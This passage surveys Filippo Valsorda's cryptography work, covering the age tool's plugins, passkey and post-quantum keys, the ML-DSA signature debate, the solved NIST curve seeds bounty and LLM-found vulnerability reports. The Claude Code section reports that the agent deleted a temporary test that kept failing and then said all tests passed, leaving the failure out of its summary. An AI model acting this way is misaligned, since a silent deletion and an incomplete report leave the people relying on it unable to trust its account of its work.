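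The method fails when a file has several recipients. If a file is addressed to Alice and Bob, Alice can recover the file key, write new content and leave Bob's header entry in place. Bob's program will accept the result even if Alice never knew his key. An authkey would therefore have to be a file's only recipient, a rule that age already applied to passphrases for the same reason. Even then, the method would show only that the sender knew the secret key. A person who receives files from two servers would need a separate key pair for each to tell them apart, and could not prove a file's origin to anyone else.

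Version 1.2.0, released in June 2024, added support for new key types that must be used alone, which was the main technical change the proposal needed. The release notes up to version 1.3.1 don't list authkey, so people who need to know who sent a file still have to arrange their own way to check.

### Plugins, hardware keys and passkeys

Developers can extend age mainly by adding new ways to encrypt the file key. Programs ignore header entries they don't recognise, so a file can have one entry for an ordinary key and another for a hardware device. Valsorda explains in *age Plugins* that a plugin is a separate program that exchanges short text messages with age. For example, if a public key starts with `age1yubikey1`, age runs `age-plugin-yubikey`.

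age chooses the plugin based on the user's key, not the encrypted file, because otherwise a stranger could send a file that started a program of their choice. age's *Releases* record a gap in this protection, fixed in version 1.2.1, that could let an attacker run an arbitrary program under certain conditions. Plugin names may now contain only letters, digits and four punctuation marks.

A YubiKey is a small USB device that keeps a private key inside it. Valsorda uses one with his password manager and has to touch the device for every decryption. Malware on his laptop could steal a password as he used it, but couldn't quietly decrypt the whole collection. Other plugins use the security chips built into Apple computers and many PCs.

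In 2025 Valsorda added support to age for passkeys, which phones and password managers can store. Many passkeys can compute a secret function that always turns the same input into the same output. *Encrypting Files with Passkeys and age* describes how age puts a different random value in each file's header, runs it through this function and uses the result to protect the file key. An attacker therefore needs the passkey again for every file.

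Each time the user gives approval, the passkey can compute two outputs. Malware could have used the second output to decrypt an extra file, so Valsorda made every file require both. The bigger limitation is that encryption also needs the passkey, so people can use this method for their own files but can't publish a key for others to encrypt to.

### Post-quantum keys

A large enough quantum computer could work out an X25519 private key from the public one, so files encrypted to that key face the same threat as recorded TLS traffic. In *KEMs and Post-Quantum age* (July 2022), Valsorda planned a second kind of key that would combine X25519 with Kyber, later standardised as ML-KEM. Go now uses the same kind of combination for TLS.

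He saw no need to lengthen the 16-byte file key. Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum method for guessing keys, has to run its steps one after another, and splitting the search between machines loses much of the advantage. An attacker who can run 2⁶⁴ operations in sequence, about a decade's work for an ordinary computer, would need around 2¹⁰⁶ operations in total to find a 128-bit key, rather than the 2⁶⁴ often cited.

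The new keys arrived in version 1.3.0 on 27 December 2025. They are nearly 2,000 characters long, which makes them much less convenient to paste. The header for one recipient grows from 168 bytes to 1,627, so the 200 KiB file for Alice and Bob would grow by 3,264 bytes instead of 346. That hardly matters for most files. The age manual warns that a file can't have both old and new keys as recipients, because a quantum attacker would attack the old one.

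In a footnote to *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), Valsorda blames much of the delay on his own "unfortunate decision" to wait for a standard way of encrypting to such combined keys. That standard depended on a research group that, by his account, took almost two years to agree on a label for the combination and did not change the design. His explanation fits the delay in 2024 and 2025 better than the earlier delay, since the final version of ML-KEM came out only in August 2024.

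Users still have to pass the `-pq` option to get a post-quantum key. In April 2026 Valsorda wrote that age would probably soon have to warn people who use the older keys, and later refuse to encrypt to them. The first example in the README of age (2026), for version 1.3.2 from August, creates an older key.

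## What does he argue in his blog and newsletter, and what does he say about AI?

Valsorda keeps everything he has written since 2013 at words.filippo.io, from Go tutorials and bug analyses to essays on funding. In July 2019 he added a newsletter, *Cryptography Dispatches*. In its first issue, *Hello World, and OpenPGP Is Broken* (2019), he promised quick, lightly edited pieces that would explain cryptography rather than comment on the news. Readers can choose issues on cryptography, on open-source maintenance or on both. They can also pay $7 an issue, though they get nothing extra for it. Valsorda explains in the newsletter that he does a task more often if there is a reward at the end.

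### Quantum computers and the 2029 deadline

Until early 2026, Valsorda thought the move to post-quantum cryptography could finish in 2035. He considered key exchange urgent because of the threat to recorded traffic, but thought signatures could wait while engineers adapted protocols to the larger post-quantum ones. He had been drafting an article making this case for months, but in April 2026 he abandoned it and argued for finishing by 2029.

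Two new papers had changed his mind. In one, Google researchers sharply lowered their estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need to break a 256-bit elliptic curve, and concluded that a fast type of machine could do it in minutes. In the other, Oratomic estimated that a slower type would need as few as 10,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google had also set 2029 as their own deadline, the earliest anyone had announced.

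Valsorda admits that he can't judge the physics, but he argues that waiting to migrate is justified only if we can be sure that no code-breaking quantum computer will exist in 2030. He doesn't see how a non-expert could listen to the experts and put the chance of one below 1%. Cryptographers normally reject far smaller risks. A reviewer once objected to one of his designs because an attacker who did an enormous amount of computation would have a 1 in 537 million chance of success. Valsorda agreed, since the usual target is 1 in 4.3 billion. He would still want to migrate now even if the most likely outcome were no code-breaking quantum computer in our lifetimes.

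This is a good argument for acting, but it assumes that migrating is much less dangerous than waiting. New cryptographic code brings new bugs, and the dispute over signatures is largely about how many bugs to expect.

### One signature or two?

Valsorda wants developers to adopt ML-DSA alone, in its smallest version, ML-DSA-44. Others would sign everything twice, with ML-DSA and an elliptic-curve scheme, and accept a message only if both signatures are valid. Go and age already combine old and new methods for encryption. Valsorda thinks that made sense for key exchange, because the keys are temporary and nobody has to store them in a standard format. Signature keys last longer, and a draft standard for combined keys lists 18 types, which developers would have to learn to handle and explain to users.

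He thinks all this work would help only if someone broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before quantum computers arrived, and he doesn't consider that worth the effort. He relies on other experts for the mathematics but claims his own expertise in the software, where he expects "exceedingly few bugs". He makes a small exception for systems that can already require several signatures.

Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed Curve25519, disputed this in June 2026. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, he made two small changes to ML-DSA software that a programmer could make by accident. One is a copying error that makes secret random numbers repeat in identical pairs. The faulty software still works with correct software and passes typical tests. But Bernstein's program can use a public key and two signatures to compute an equivalent of the private key in one second on one laptop core,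 and then forge signatures on any message.

Bernstein estimates that 18% of ML-DSA keys will be breakable in 2027 because of bugs like these. He puts the figure for Ed25519, an established elliptic-curve scheme, at 1.6%. He also assumes that one severe bug in five, such as a memory error, lets an attacker bypass the other signature as well. For keys that use both schemes, this gives:

| What the attacker exploits | Share of keys |
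|---|---|
| An ML-DSA bug that also bypasses Ed25519 (a fifth of 18%) | 3.60% |
| Separate bugs in both (1.6% of the other 14.4%) | 0.23% |
| An Ed25519 bug that also bypasses ML-DSA (a fifth of 1.6%, among the 82% of keys with sound ML-DSA) | 0.26% |
| **Total** | **4.09%** |

The percentages are rough, but the ranking doesn't depend on them much. The second signature would make things worse only if Ed25519 software had severe bugs more often than the much newer ML-DSA software. Bernstein adds that elliptic curves will still help after the first quantum computer arrives, because it will be expensive and slow. In his model, it breaks about 33,000 keys in its first year. He also finds Valsorda inconsistent for warning that one broken key a month could be catastrophic while accepting a few bugs, any of which could break far more keys than that.

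Valsorda's main objection is delay, which Bernstein addresses less thoroughly. Bernstein notes that a detailed specification for double signatures in TLS already exists and needs little new code beyond ML-DSA itself, but he doesn't examine the general claims about how much work they add. He also doesn't share Valsorda's urgency. In his model, adding ML-DSA to Ed25519 does slightly more harm than good over the next five years, but moderate changes to the numbers reverse that result, so he doesn't recommend for or against adding it. A project that can add both signatures without delay should probably follow Bernstein. Valsorda's case is stronger where many organisations would first have to agree on formats, provided that 2029 is the right deadline.

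### Where did the NIST curves come from?

Many elliptic-curve signatures use P-256 or one of its sister curves, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. The designers derived each curve by hashing a 20-byte seed, so that nobody could directly choose a curve with a hidden weakness. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation. If the agency had known of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

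According to rumour, Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise", then forgot the wording. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered $12,288 for the inputs behind five seeds, or $36,864 if the winner gave the money to charity. Eleven other people contributed to the bounty. Valsorda didn't believe the NSA had rigged the curves, but he wanted to end the speculation, and he hoped people who crack passwords would try millions of sentences.

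On 15 October 2026 ten Anthropic researchers claimed the full bounty after solving the problem with the company's Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps", so there was no sentence to find. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, confirms that the researchers gave the tripled prize to ISRG, the non-profit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

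The seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

1. Start drand48 with the current time, counted in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Take the next 20 bytes it produces as a candidate seed.
3. Hash the candidate and derive a curve from the result.
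4. If the curve fails the standard's requirements, go back to step 2.

For P-256 the starting number is 871696354, or 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed. Valsorda checked the claim by reimplementing the procedure in Go. A wrong explanation would have practically no chance of reproducing even one 20-byte seed, and this one reproduces all five.

It also shows how little choice the NSA had. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could pick any of them, and then any of the first 16 usable candidates, it had about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to exploit 70 bits of freedom to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. That is about a trillion times as many possibilities, so the same search with 30 bits would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of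 success.

Someone could still have found a more common kind of weak curve in a billion tries. Valsorda answers with an older argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who thought it implausible that outside researchers would have missed such a large class of weak curves for so long.

The six starting times that Valsorda lists produce 21 usable seeds, but the standards contain only 10 of them. At P-256's starting time, for example, the 876th candidate was also usable, and nobody knows why the NSA passed over it. Valsorda wonders whether a bug gave the wrong answer half the time, or whether the program also used drand48 to check the curves and so skipped some candidates. He found no explanation that fits well, so his estimate allows for 16 candidates rather than one.

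He now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, partly because cryptographers have since found safer ways to implement them. He noted that this came just as post-quantum signatures were about to replace the curves.

### Three bugs for Claude Code

Valsorda tells readers that he almost never posts about AI. When he does, he writes about large language models (LLMs) as tools for his own work. In his posts on debugging and vulnerability reports, he takes no position on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

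In late October 2025 he wrote Go's ML-DSA code in four days, streaming the work live. When he finished, the code rejected every valid signature. He searched for the cause for half an hour, gave up for the night and handed the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, Valsorda says he mostly expected it to flail, but it found the bug within minutes.

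An ML-DSA signer computes a set of large numbers, keeps only their leading part and hashes it. The verifier reconstructs that leading part from the signature and checks that it has the same hash. Valsorda's verifier extracted the leading part twice. This is like counting the whole thousands in 7,345, which gives 7, and then counting the whole thousands in 7, which gives 0. The verifier was hashing mostly zeros, so the check always failed.

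He then restored an older version of the code with two bugs he had already fixed. ML-DSA signing discards some signatures and tries again, and in one bug, two wrong constants made it repeat this forever. Valsorda had taken an hour or two to find that bug, and Claude Code found it faster. It then stopped, although the tests still failed because of the other bug, a value that was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes. This one had been easier for Valsorda to find. Claude Code found it too, but needed a fresh session and took some wrong turns.

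Valsorda calls this three out of three "with no help", which is a little generous. In each prompt he gave the agent the location of the code and the command to run the tests. In the first he also mentioned that a particular intermediate value differed between signing and verifying, which pointed towards the bug. In the second he suggested that the program was rejecting every attempt. The sample is also small and far from random, since one programmer made all three mistakes in the same code in the same week. Each bug made an existing test fail, so the agent knew there was a bug and could check its answer. The trial doesn't show that it would have found bugs like Bernstein's, which pass typical tests.

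Valsorda disclosed that Anthropic had given him and other open-source maintainers a few free months of its Claude Max subscription. He said the company had not asked him to write anything.

He was much less impressed by the fixes. He threw the first one away and reorganised the code himself. The transcript he posted (FiloSottile, 2025) shows that Claude Code had left the faulty function in place and added a near copy for the verifier to use. It had also written a temporary test to confirm its diagnosis. That test kept failing after the fix, so the agent deleted it and reported that all tests passed. The known correct signatures did pass, so the fault may have been in the temporary test, but the agent's summary didn't mention the failure.

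This matters less for how Valsorda wants to use the tool. If an LLM only tells him where a bug is, he can look for himself and write his own fix, and a wrong answer wastes a few minutes of his time. He would like an agent to start automatically whenever a test fails, and to notify him only if it finds the cause before he does.

### Do vulnerability reports still deserve special treatment?

By June 2026 Valsorda had gone much further, writing in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that LLMs were as good as almost any security researcher. He also questioned a rule he used to teach new members of Go's security team.

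He thinks maintainers should treat bug reports and proposed changes as presents, which they are free to ignore. Vulnerability reports were the exception. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps it secret during an embargo period, as Valsorda did with Ticketbleed. In return, maintainers respond quickly, keep the researcher informed and give public credit. They owe the researcher this because the report gives them an insight they lacked and time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. Valsorda argues that the insight and the time have both lost much of their value.

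The insight used to be scarce, but maintainers can now run the same models as the researchers. In a footnote, he conceded that not quite everyone could run them yet, but he expected open models to catch up within one to three months. Aas (2026), who works at ISRG, similarly writes that most LLM-written reports a project received in 2025 were likely to be worthless, while each one it receives in 2026 probably points to a real bug, even if it gets the severity wrong. Aas also warns that many projects can't afford a thorough LLM audit. An outsider's report is still worth more to those projects than Valsorda's argument implies.

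Maintainers now lack the time to work out which findings are real. Valsorda argues that a stranger can't do this for them, because they have to check the stranger's report as carefully as an LLM's raw output. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations, reports much the same problem. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours or days to assess, that several people often send the same one, and that many describe real bugs that aren't security flaws. curl had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. A few days before publishing his post, Valsorda had argued that this went too far, but by the time he wrote it, he could no longer defend answering such reports as the best way to protect users.

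Secrecy is also worth less if attackers can find the same flaw with their own LLM. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) had already reported from Red Hat that independent groups were finding identical flaws during embargoes. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes publishing a proposed fix for a web library and seeing attempts to exploit the flaw on his server minutes later. His agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. That example only partly supports Valsorda, because a hint made the flaw much easier to find, so keeping the hint private still had some value.

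Valsorda concludes that maintainers should focus on sorting findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones, and that they should probably run automatic LLM checks on their code.

Avery Pennarun expects the flood to end. He argues that once projects release fewer flaws, the remaining ones will be hard to find again, and that it may be a mistake to change the rules for a short period. Valsorda replied that the situation will last at least as long as the models keep improving, and that he was describing the present rather than making a long-term prediction. Pennarun's view gets some support from Aas, who guesses that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, although he expects most other projects to remain very exposed.

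Frederik Braun objected that some reports are still special, and said projects should publish clearer standards so that researchers can meet a higher bar. Valsorda agreed that extremely severe flaws and highly trusted reporters need a separate process. This is a large concession, because maintainers can't recognise a severe report without looking at it. They would still have to read incoming reports, even if they no longer owed every sender a prompt and careful answer.

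William Woodruff mostly agreed with Valsorda. Woodruff assesses well over a dozen reports a week, many of them about real defects with no clear effect on a typical user, and the volume has made him much less inclined to use coordinated disclosure. He said a project can now ban people who send rubbish, because someone else's LLM will soon produce a better report of the same flaw. Valsorda said this would have been unimaginable a year earlier.

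Juho Forsén, one of the most prolific reporters of Go security flaws, argued instead that projects should invest more in relationships with individual researchers. Valsorda accepted that this would have been worthwhile in Forsén's case, but doubted that it would be worthwhile often enough. He compared it to training new contributors who may leave after a month or two.

A later pilot by GitHub and Microsoft supports Forsén's emphasis on trust. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This suggests that outsiders can do much of the sorting if they have the resources and the maintainers' trust. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, after outside firms helped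 to check them, but knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. The company may not hear of every patch, but the large gap between disclosures and known patches fits Valsorda's view that finding flaws is no longer the hard part.
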